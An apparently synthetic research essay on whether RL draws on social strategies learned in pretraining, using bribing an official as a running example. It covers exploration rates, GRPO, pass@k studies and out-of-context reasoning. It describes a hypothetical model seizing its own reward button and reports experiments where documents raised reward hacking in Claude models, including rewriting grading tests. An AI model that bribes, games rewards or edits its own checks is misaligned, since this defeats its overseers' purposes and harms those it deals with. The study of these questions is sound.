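# Knowing about social strategies versus carrying them out: what reinforcement learning inherits from pretraining and what it must build

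## What is the difference between knowing a social strategy and carrying it out?

Large language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about how people persuade, bargain, bribe and get institutions to serve their purposes, so they can explain these strategies. People disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behaviour, can teach it to use that knowledge almost at once, or whether dealing with a live person who responds is a separate skill that training would still have to build.

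### How the models are trained

Training usually begins with pretraining. A developer has the model predict each next piece of a very large body of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. The writing includes handbooks of negotiation as well as novels, court transcripts and forum threads in which people actually negotiate, and a pretrained model can continue any of these in the same style. It doesn't have a settled habit of helping the user, so developers usually add assistant training, in which they give the model examples of good answers and then train it further towards answers that human raters prefer. At this stage the model also learns to decline some requests, normally including requests for help with bribing someone.

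Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's own sampled behaviour more or less likely according to a reward. The unit is the episode, one complete interaction, such as a negotiation from the opening to a deal or a walk-away. Where the reward is outcome-based, only the ending counts. A model that sells used cars for a reward equal to the agreed price gets the same credit for its greeting, its bluff and its well-timed concession. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that raise

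$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each possible message in the light of the conversation so far. No term refers to how the price came about, so a lie that raises the price raises $J$ as well. And the average runs over episodes that the model itself produces, which means that RL can only reinforce what the model at least occasionally tries.

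That last point separates language models from older RL systems that started from nothing in a closed game. A program that learns chess by playing itself, beginning with random moves, may become stronger than any human, but it will never offer its opponent money to resign. It can only choose among legal chess moves, and bribery is not one of them, so longer training makes no difference. A language model can output any text, including an offer of money, and its pretraining data includes accounts of people who made such offers. The strategy therefore has some chance of appearing in the episodes from which RL learns.

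### Knowledge, disposition and skill

When a language model fails to use a strategy that would have worked in a negotiation, several different defects could be responsible, and the phrase "can't do it" covers all of them.

The model may lack descriptive knowledge, which means it can't state what a strategy is, when it works and what its steps are. Perhaps little has been written about the subject, such as how a particular ministry awards its contracts. An examiner can check for this knowledge by asking the model.

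A model may also know a strategy well but have no disposition to use it. For example, a model fresh from assistant training may explain how kickback schemes operate and be able to write the message that would start one, but decline to write it. Asking the model about the strategy won't reveal this gap, so one has to vary the instructions or the incentives and see whether the behaviour appears.

The remaining possibility is that the model knows the strategy and tries it, but does it badly because it lacks skill in live execution, which means choosing each move in light of the counterpart's last reply. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in simulated car sales, separating an agent's grasp of what the other side wants from its use of that grasp to get better terms. Only a test with a responsive counterpart can expose this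 lack of skill, and its results need careful interpretation because they also depend on what the agent has to offer. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) illustrates the difference with two weightlifters who share the same technique. The man who lifts 150 pounds is stronger than the man who lifts 100, but no more skilled. Similarly, a bidder with the cheapest product may win the contract despite sending clumsy messages.

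A model may fail to carry out a social strategy because it lacks the disposition, the skill or the knowledge, and these defects look alike in a table of results. For example, a model that refuses to bribe and a model that bribes ineptly both close no corrupt deals. But the defects require very different amounts of work from RL. If only the disposition is missing, RL has to raise the frequency of something the model can already do, which researchers call elicitation. If skill is missing, RL has to improve the behaviour itself. Missing knowledge is even harder to fix, because a single reward at the end of an episode is a very poor way to teach a model details such as a ministry's procurement rules.

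### Winning over an official

Suppose an agent, human or model, acts for a supplier and is trying to win over an official who has discretion over a contract. Before the two speak, the agent can learn from text what the official controls, what needs a colleague's signature, which criteria the tender rules set, and who audits the decision. It can also learn which arguments are available, such as price, reliability or local jobs, and which inducements, from a lawful improvement in the offer to a bribe. Text also covers the penalties for bribery and the usual advice to learn about someone before asking for anything.

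Once the conversation starts, the agent makes a remark to sound the official out. The official answers that he would have to see how that fits the timetable. He may simply be worried about the timetable, or he may be refusing politely, inviting a better offer, or frightened. The agent can learn all four readings from a handbook, but not which one applies to this official. If it works out that he mostly fears being blamed if the supplier fails, it has to drop its argument about price, however well prepared, and talk about guarantees. It also has to know when to stop, because people talk themselves out of deals they have already won, and one message too many after an improper hint may bring in the police.

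Writing all this down beforehand, with a branch for every reply, would take an enormous plan. If each reply falls into one of five kinds and the conversation runs to eight exchanges, the plan needs $5^8 = 390{,}625$ paths, and the agent still has to decide which kind each reply is. Handbooks use maxims instead, such as "when they hesitate, ask a question". A maxim covers thousands of branches, but the hard part is then judging whether it fits the moment.

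*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between spectators and participants in theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes and wants. In most tests, the model is a spectator that predicts what a character in a story will do next, and a rule of thumb can often give the answer. A participant who does not know the other person's mind must ask questions, judge when the answers are enough, and work out what revealing a piece of information would change before revealing it. The agent facing the official is a participant throughout.

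### Ryle's argument and the reply to it

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the general problem its classic form in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagines a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and can recite them, but he may still play stupidly. At the critical moment, he may not think of the right maxim, may not see that it applies, or may not see how to apply it. Ryle's other examples include persuading juries. He also observes that people who give good advice about behaviour sometimes behave badly themselves, because advising is a separate skill with its own techniques.

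His target was the doctrine he called intellectualism, on which an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers some truth or rule and then applies it. Against it he set a regress. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well required considering a further rule, that further act would need a rule as well, and nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version with three premises:

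1. Whoever performs an action employs knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate the proposition.

Contemplating is an action, so premise 1 applies to it. Premise 2 then supplies another proposition, which premise 3 requires contemplating too, and so on forever.

Defenders of intellectualism reject the third premise. A person leaving a room can act on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door without rehearsing that fact. Intellectualists also restrict the first premise to intentional acts. A clown who tumbles on purpose employs know-how, unlike a clumsy man who trips, and contemplating a proposition may be no more intentional than tripping. These replies stop the regress as stated, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a repair by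 the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who starts from intelligent performance, whether or not it is intentional. Applying one maxim to a situation and leaving the others aside can be intelligent or stupid even if nobody chose to do it. This version is closest to the case of the agent and the official, because when the agent fails, it has usually encountered the right maxim. The argument continues, since intellectualists have an answer to this version too, which depends on what it means for a performance to "manifest" knowledge.

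Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson are the best-known defenders of the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. In their 2001 account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a person at the poolside can learn this by watching an instructor point at a swimmer, and still be unable to swim. They answered that the person must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about it that is tied to doing it. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem, and other critics suspect that the phrase assumes the know-how it is meant to explain.

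Their later paper bears more directly on conversation. Stanley and Williamson define skill at an activity as a disposition to form knowledge that can guide particular instances of it. (They use "disposition" broadly, as when we say glass has a disposition to break. Elsewhere in this report it means a tendency to use a strategy.) A skilled talker knows at one point that she should speak now and at another that she should stop now. Each of these is knowledge of a fact, and they accept that some of this knowledge can only be acquired when the time to act comes. Someone who knew only general formulas would still have to find the instance that fits the situation.

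Ryle's account and Stanley and Williamson's both imply that a high score on a written test about negotiation does not show that the candidate can negotiate. Ryle holds that being able to recite truths, however many, does not amount to skill. Stanley and Williamson hold that skill is a matter of knowing truths, but that the decisive ones are about the particular situation and could not have been in a handbook. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney argues that recent writers treat "knowing how" and "knowing that" as names for two kinds of mental state, when Ryle was using the phrases in a technical sense against one particular doctrine. Her puppy knows how to sit on command and knows that he should, and she counts this as one piece of knowledge.

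Philosophy cannot settle how large a gap a given learner has between knowing a social strategy and carrying it out. Ryle's example of the chess player shows that a person *might* know all the maxims and still play badly, but not that this is common or takes long to correct. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model that has read about hesitant officials also tends to interpret a hesitation correctly and, if it doesn't, how many episodes of practice it needs.

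### Two positions and what they predict

The inheritance view holds that the starting model, before the RL run, can already carry out the strategy some of the time, and RL only has to make it do so reliably. Its supporters can point to pretraining text, which contains examples of people using strategies as well as advice about them. To predict the next line of a transcript in which a buyer has just objected to the price, a model has to produce roughly what a seller would say, and producing that line is already making the move. On this view, swimming is also a poor comparison. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, models a practical grasp of a task on a computer program, which breaks the task into operations that the system can already execute. No book breaks swimming into operations that a non-swimmer can already execute. But the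 basic operation in persuasion by text is writing the next message, which a language model can do from the start. It also writes each message with the whole conversation before it, so it doesn't need a plan with 390,625 branches.

If that is right, reward should rise within a few updates, and training should need few episodes and little variety in counterparts. Simply instructing the model to use the strategy should produce much of the gain without any RL. The gain should also carry over to new people and subjects, because training has changed how often the model uses a general strategy it already had. For example, a model trained on simulated procurement officials should also do better with a simulated landlord.

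On the construction view, a model can't learn the part of a social strategy that matters from reading. A sales transcript records what the seller said, but seldom what she noticed, and never how the buyer would have answered had she said something else. Pretraining also favours the likely next line, which is often mediocre salesmanship. Above all, nobody replies to the model during pretraining as the buyer replied to the seller, so it gets no practice in seeing how its own words affect someone and adjusting them. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, lists bribery and persuasion among the ordinary ways in which people influence one another's minds, and says that they "then modify their treatments in the light of the results produced". Reinforcement learning would have to build this ability to adjust to results.

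RL should then improve the model quickly at first, through easy changes such as a bolder opening price, and slowly after that. It should also be expensive, because the model needs to practise with counterparts who respond as people do, and real people are slow and expensive to use. Simulated people cost less, but a model may learn to exploit quirks that no human shares. Practice is harder still for coercion and bribery, because a failed attempt on a real official can lead to an investigation, which rules out thousands of tries. Gains should mostly be limited to counterparts similar to those the model practised with.

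Transfer is probably the weakest of these tests on its own. Ryle distinguishes drill, which teaches a circus seal a fixed trick, from training, which teaches a recruit to judge and correct his own performance. A skill that RL built from scratch through training in Ryle's sense would transfer to new counterparts just as an inherited strategy would. A better test gives the starting model clear instructions and permission to use the strategy, then compares it with the RL-trained model when both face counterparts that neither has met. If the instructions close most of the gap, RL mainly changed the model's disposition. If the instructed model tries the strategy but handles the replies badly where the trained model handles them well, RL has built a skill.

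## Why would a strategy known from text be easy for reinforcement learning to find?

RL can only reinforce what the model at least occasionally tries, so much depends on how often the starting model tries a given strategy. Pretraining largely determines this frequency.

Knowledge from text could matter so much because a model that has it doesn't need to discover a strategy by accident. Suppose a developer trains a model by pressing a reward button whenever the model makes her smile. An RL system that starts from nothing would have to hit the button by accident before it could learn that pressing it produces reward. A pretrained language model already knows this from its training text, which includes explanations of reinforcement learning and stories about machines that seize their own reward. If asked whether pressing the button would earn more reward than amusing the developer, it will answer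 yes. It then only has to act on that answer once for RL to start strengthening the behaviour.

One can object that a model may know a fact without being motivated to act on it. People know that their brains contain reward circuits, for example, but most don't organise their lives around stimulating them.

The behaviour can begin without a motive. A language model acts by predicting a continuation, and its training text often features a machine told to make someone smile. In some of those stories, the machine goes for its reward button. If the model gives that continuation a small but real probability, it will sometimes output it, whether or not it wants reward. The action earns high reward, so RL makes it more frequent, and a lasting tendency forms afterwards. The same would apply to bribery if a tender negotiation looks enough like the opening of a corruption story. The important factor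 at the start is how often the model produces the behaviour, which we can reason about quantitatively.

### How long RL waits for a first success

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode succeeds by the strategy in question, and let $N$ be the number of episodes in one training step, after which the algorithm updates the weights. A step contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected wait for the first success is

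$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^N} \approx \frac{1}{Np} \text{ steps}$$

where the approximation holds when $Np$ is small.

A realistic value of $N$ is 128, which Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* to train models to sell under commercial contracts. The wait is then about 8 steps if $p$ is one in a thousand, and about 8 million steps if $p$ is one in a billion. Their main runs lasted 104 steps, or 13,312 episodes. A strategy that the starting model uses successfully once in a thousand episodes would appear about 13 times in such a run. If the model used it successfully once in a million episodes, it would appear about once in 75 runs.

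The number $p$ combines knowledge, disposition and skill. If a model can write a competent bribe but declines to in all but one in a billion episodes, a line in its instructions permitting bribery might raise $p$ by several orders of magnitude, enough to turn a hopeless search into a short one. Permission would raise $p$ much less for a model that already tries bribery often but does it badly.

### What the algorithm does with a success

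Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm for language models, trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same task. The developer samples a group of $G$ episodes of one task and scores each episode. Episode $i$ then gets an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm makes the text of episodes with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, within a cap on how far one update can go.

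When a group of attempts includes a rare success, GRPO reinforces it strongly. For example, if one of eight attempts at the same negotiation wins and scores 1, while the others fail and score 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The winning attempt then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each losing attempt gets about −0.38. In general, a single win in a group of $G$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$.

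If all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that where the model always fails there is no correct behaviour to reinforce, and where it always succeeds there is no incorrect behaviour to penalise. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is about 99% when the model succeeds half the time and 0.8% when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Akgül and colleagues also report a proof by Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the popular RL algorithms all optimise some increasing function of the success probability, and that doing so is only worthwhile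 where the model already succeeds at a non-trivial rate.

### Five good turns in a row

Winning over an official takes several turns, and $p$ depends on the chance of success at each one. Suppose it takes five turns, and that at each one the model has a one in ten chance of writing a message that suits the last reply, given that the earlier turns went well. Then $p = 0.1^5 = 0.00001$, and the wait is about 780 steps. The model may know all five moves from pretraining, but the wait is long because it seldom makes them one after another at the right moments.

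This is where the dispute between inheritance and construction gets its numbers. At one in five per turn, the wait falls from 780 steps to about 24. At one in two, about 4 of the 128 episodes in the very first step succeed. Someone who thinks pretraining teaches a model to respond to people as well as to describe them should expect a per-turn figure near the top of this range, and then RL has little to search for. Someone who thinks it mostly teaches maxims should expect one near the bottom or below it. (The product is also a bit pessimistic, since real conversations forgive some clumsy turns and usually offer more than one route to a deal. On the other hand, errors can compound.)

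If the developer rewards each good turn separately, RL can reinforce the strategy one turn at a time. About 13 of the first 128 episodes receive a reward for their first message alone. Once RL has made that message reliable, the chance of a good next turn is again one in ten. The total wait is then the sum of the waits for the five turns, whereas a reward for only the full strategy requires all five one-in-ten chances to succeed in the same episode.

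Tabacof and Joglekar chose not to score individual turns, because doing so requires either a judge or a rule about concessions, and either would build in the strategy that the model was supposed to learn. They reward the seller once, at the end, on a scale from 0 for the worst feasible contract to 1 for the best. The seller gets −0.3 if there is no deal, and there are small deductions for malformed messages and for prolonging the negotiation. Two closed deals seldom have exactly the same value, so nearly every group contains differences that GRPO can learn from, and learning can begin almost immediately.

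I think RL can find ordinary bargaining much more easily than bribery. A slightly firmer opening price tends to get a slightly better deal, so a graded reward reinforces each small step. An incomplete bribe gets nothing, or leads the other party to call the police. A mild threat might win a mild concession, which would put threats somewhere in between. RL also strengthens whatever already earns some reward, which can make the model try a rare strategy even less often than it did at the start.

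### Coverage: what pretraining puts within reach

The argument so far has simply assumed values for $p$. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when predicting text leaves a model with enough probability on good responses for later training to use. They measure this with

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

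Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a complete response, $\pi$ a source of good responses and $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of responses drawn from $\pi$ to which $\hat\pi$ assigns at most $1/N$ of the probability that $\pi$ does, so a *low* value means good coverage.

Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity determines how well Best-of-N works. Best-of-N draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With about $N$ draws, it falls short of the good source by roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for it to do well. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

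Their main theorem explains why pretraining produces good coverage. Pretraining reduces the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts each piece of text, and these errors add up over a whole response. A bound based on the total error suggests that the number of draws must grow exponentially with the length of the response, which would be a serious problem for long conversations. They show that coverage can be much better than this bound suggests, and that it improves with the number of training examples at a rate that does not explicitly depend on length. This is because the training objective uses a logarithm. A model that makes a training example $N$ times too unlikely incurs a penalty of about $\log N$ for it, so a model that badly missed many examples could not be the one that fits the data best. In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, total error grew in proportion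 to length while coverage stayed about the same. The theorem applies to the best-fitting model, and they also show that ordinary gradient descent can lose coverage on long sequences.

This coverage is measured against the training text, so the text must itself contain the behaviour one wants. If the training distribution succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and the model misses a share $\varepsilon$ of that distribution, Chen and colleagues get an error of at most about $10\varepsilon$ on the task. More generally, a success rate of $q$ in the text gives a bound of $\varepsilon/q$. So if one in a million relevant transcripts shows a well-executed bribe, $\varepsilon$ has to be below one in a million before the guarantee means anything. In their simplest example, a rare event may be missing from the training sample, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. The cross-entropy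 is then infinite, but coverage hardly suffers because the event is so rare. Good coverage is therefore reassuring about the average response, but RL would still never sample that event, which matters if it is the behaviour one wants.

I expect pretraining to cover haggling and flattery well, because people often write them down. It probably covers the details of bribery less well, because people who are good at bribing officials try not to leave a written record.

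### Does RL only reweight what the model could already do?

Researchers have argued most about this in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is also the chance that a training step with $k$ attempts at that problem contains a success. A problem with a pass@1 of 1% has a pass@256 of 92%.

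(To estimate the measure without much noise, they draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ include a correct one.)

In the mathematics tests, which used pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the RL-trained models solved more problems than the starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. If RL had taught the models to solve problems they could not solve before, they should have stayed ahead however many attempts both got. The following figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model on held-out competition problems as GRPO training went on.

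| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) made the model far more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American competition, the starting model could solve 23. The RL model could solve 19, all of which the starting model could also solve. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

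A model can guess a numerical answer if it gets hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems. Of 25 hard school problems that the starting model got right, 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same for programs, which are very hard to guess because they must pass every test. They also tried to show that the starting model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, but that analysis used two problems, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

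Akgül and colleagues looked at where the changes occur within a solution. They had a starting model solve problems, and at each piece of text they checked which piece the RL-trained version would have preferred. The two disagreed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly ones where the starting model was itself very uncertain. The preferred piece was on average about the starting model's second choice. (They write that it was always among the top five; their own table has exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.)

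They then let the starting model write, swapped in the RL model's choice wherever the two models' choices differed, and recovered the RL model's accuracy exactly. Both models always output their top choice, so replacing every difference was bound to reproduce the RL model's solution. The informative findings are that so few swaps were needed and that random swaps at the same positions didn't help.

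Small changes to individual words can also add up to an episode that the starting model would almost never have produced. Changing 2% of a 1,000-piece solution means making 20 changes. If the starting model would have made each of those choices one time in five, it would make all 20 together about once in $10^{14}$ attempts. Its true success rate is far higher because many other routes lead to the right answer. Still, a strategy is not necessarily easy to sample just because each changed word was already the model's second choice. The same multiplication applies over five turns with a hesitant official.

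Their training experiment is better evidence. They took 50 problems that the starting model solved only some of the time and sampled 20 attempts at each. They then trained the model only at the positions where it was uncertain, making choices from correct attempts more likely and choices from incorrect attempts less likely. The model generated no new attempts during training. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 35.3% to 44.0%, compared with 43.6% for the better of two full RL runs. They put the cost at $25 and estimate that the RL run cost $103,000. So 1,000 samples from the starting model contained most of what RL training added. One starting model, Mistral-7B, averaged only 5.6% before training, 5.5% after RL and 8.9% with the cheaper method. This is about what we would expect, since a model that rarely succeeds has to wait a long time for its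 first success.

I think the case for reweighting is good for mathematics at this scale. But the models and training runs are fairly small, and Yue and colleagues explicitly leave open whether much more RL could take a model beyond what it could already do.

### How RL could get beyond the starting model

The exploration argument doesn't rule that out, because $p$ changes during training. Suppose a developer begins with conversations that need only two good turns. If the model produces a good turn one time in ten, $p$ is 0.01, and a step of 128 episodes contains about one success. Suppose training on these conversations raises the per-turn rate to nine in ten, and the improvement carries over to longer conversations. A five-turn conversation now succeeds 59% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 for the starting model. RL can therefore produce behavior that was practically out of reach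 at the beginning, even though at every stage it only strengthens what the model samples.

This is the hope behind prolonged RL and behind curricula, which order tasks from easy to hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point. The hope depends on the "carries over" step, and experiments on combining skills give the best evidence about it.

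Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report encouraging results in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and solutions whose trees had shapes absent from training, although it stayed weak on some lopsided shapes. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k hides this kind of learning. That seems right to me, since pass@k doesn't measure how a model put its solution together, only whether it solved the problem.

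*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the model needed the answer to one to solve the other. Models trained with RL on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained with RL on ordinary problems. The scores were 69% against 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% against 58% for a 30-billion-parameter model. These are averages over eight attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the starting model would have solved the same chains given hundreds of attempts.

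In other experiments, models failed to combine the skills they had learned. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills may not be enough for a task that combines them, although practice on the combined task also improves the separate skills.

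*Select and Improve* (2026) probably comes closest to explaining the disagreement. Its models learned to solve small algebra problems from worked examples, and were then trained with RL on chains of three to five such problems. RL produced large gains on these longer chains if the worked examples had included some chains of two, but no gain if they had included none, even though the model could solve every part. The paper notes a tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

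I suspect $p$ explains the difference. A model that has never seen two problems chained may almost never chain them correctly, so every group scores zero and GRPO has nothing to compare. After the model has seen a few examples, some groups contain both correct and incorrect attempts. If so, RL can build new combinations out of old skills, provided that the starting model already produces the simplest combinations at a reasonable rate. Pretraining text is full of whole negotiations, so a language model has presumably seen the relevant moves chained together many times. A developer training a negotiator would still do better to give it complete conversations than separate drills in opening, probing and closing.

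### A maths problem doesn't answer back

I'm wary of carrying these results over to persuasion or bargaining in either direction. In mathematics the model writes the whole episode. In a conversation the counterpart writes part of it, so the probability of an episode is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the model's message at turn $t$, $o_t$ the counterpart's reply, and $h_t$ the conversation up to that point. RL adjusts only the factors $\pi_\theta$. The counterpart supplies the others, and with them the situations in which the model gets to practise. A strategy's $p$ is therefore a fact about a pair. The same message may work on one official in three and on another never.

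This also makes the many-attempts test hard to interpret. If a model wins one of 256 negotiations, it may have found a good approach that RL could strengthen, or it may have met a buyer who gives in easily. With a simulated buyer, researchers can restart the same negotiation many times to find out which. They can't do that with a person, who remembers the last attempt. The test measures what RL has to work with, and a high pass@256 wouldn't help the supplier's agent in any case, because the official won't sit through 256 approaches.

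Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their models gave a single answer, which was graded once, and had no chance to revise it after feedback. They suggest that training over many turns might generate experience beyond what pretraining supplied. If they are right, models would have more to learn from RL in conversation than in mathematics, which is roughly what the construction view claims.

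But replies also help the model during the episode. A buyer who says "that's not what I asked" tells the seller where she went wrong, whereas a wrong step in a proof gives no sign of the error. A model that can use such a remark may succeed in an episode where multiplying the per-turn odds would predict failure. Accuracy on competition problems doesn't show whether pretrained models can do this, so it has to be measured in conversation.

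## Does reading about a behaviour make a model carry it out?

The reward button example assumed that a model that has read about machines seizing their own reward will occasionally do the same. The inheritance view rests on the more general assumption that text about a behaviour makes a model at least somewhat likely to carry it out. Researchers have tested this by training models on descriptions of a behaviour and then watching what the models do.

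### Text that describes and text that enacts

Suppose a negotiation handbook contains the advice "when the buyer hesitates, ask a question". In the transcript of a sale, a buyer hesitates and the seller asks what is worrying him. A model that learns by predicting the next word practises predicting the advice when it trains on the handbook, and the seller's question when it trains on the transcript.

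Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, write the two training losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

where $s$ is the description of a procedure, $c$ a context that points to it, $x$ a particular input, and $y$ the correct output for that input. Training on the handbook lowers the first loss, so the model becomes more likely to write the advice when the subject comes up. In the transcript, $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the seller's next line. The second loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which contains the same probability that RL later adjusts. This is why the inheritance view can treat predicting a transcript as close to performing. Nothing in the first loss favours asking a question when a real buyer hesitates, and Cook and colleagues show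 experimentally that lowering it does not by itself push a model towards the behaviour.

Much writing both describes behaviour and enacts it. A court report on a corruption case is mostly description, but it may quote messages the parties exchanged. A novel enacts its characters' schemes, but the novelist writes both sides and decides when the victim believes the con man. A forum quarrel consists entirely of enactment, by people who really disagree.

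Skilled bribers leave few records, so models probably learn about bribery mainly from descriptions in journalism, court judgments and compliance manuals. For bribery, the inheritance view therefore depends heavily on descriptions carrying over into a model's conduct.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, one called Pangolin answers in German, and another gives the opposite of an adjective. They fine-tuned language models (continued training them on a small extra set of text) on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots carrying out their tasks. Then they asked each model a question as if it were one of the chatbots. The prompt didn't mention the task, and the model had to answer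 without writing out any reasoning first. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use information from its training that is absent from the prompt.

Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each chatbot description did not get it to carry out the described task. It did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots raised it further, but the examples had no effect without the paraphrases.

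Pretraining text describes well-known strategies in thousands of different ways, so the need for paraphrases is a weak objection to the inheritance view. But it does suggest that a strategy described in only one or two places will have little effect on the model's behaviour.

Larger models did better, mostly at following the descriptions, since even the smallest models learned to recall them when asked. Performance dropped when the model had to connect two facts from different documents, such as that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored 9% on these tasks.

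The last experiment added RL. Berglund and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for film reviews and gave it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin found the bonus quickly, and after 500 updates they wrote in German 88% of the time. Control models trained on the same data without those descriptions, a difference of less than 10%. They never found the bonus, and their reward levelled off at 0.94, compared with 9.16 for the models that had trained on the descriptions. These are averages over 50 runs.

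This small experiment illustrates the sampling argument from the previous section. The description made a rare behaviour, replying in German, common enough for RL to find and reinforce. But replying in German is a single step, and a model that has read a lot of German can already do it.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Later experiments used documents about the model itself instead of invented chatbots. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues worked with pretrained versions of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as exaggerating a phone's features in a review meant to be accurate. The researchers generated one set of documents claiming that Claude always does this when it can, and another claiming that it never does.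 Neither set demonstrates reward hacking, but both discuss it at length with similar keywords, so comparing them separates the effect of the claims from the effect of merely reading about the subject.

In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One model in the series showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues couldn't explain why. The models' private notes changed more than their behaviour. In the largest model, the share of responses with notes about how to get reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%.

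They also tried a more blatant hack, in which the model rewrites the test that grades its own code. Haiku attempted this in 0.02% of cases without the documents and in 0.09% after reading that Claude always hacks. Only the model with those documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. Even at that rate, RL with 128 episodes per training step would come across a success about every 27 steps.

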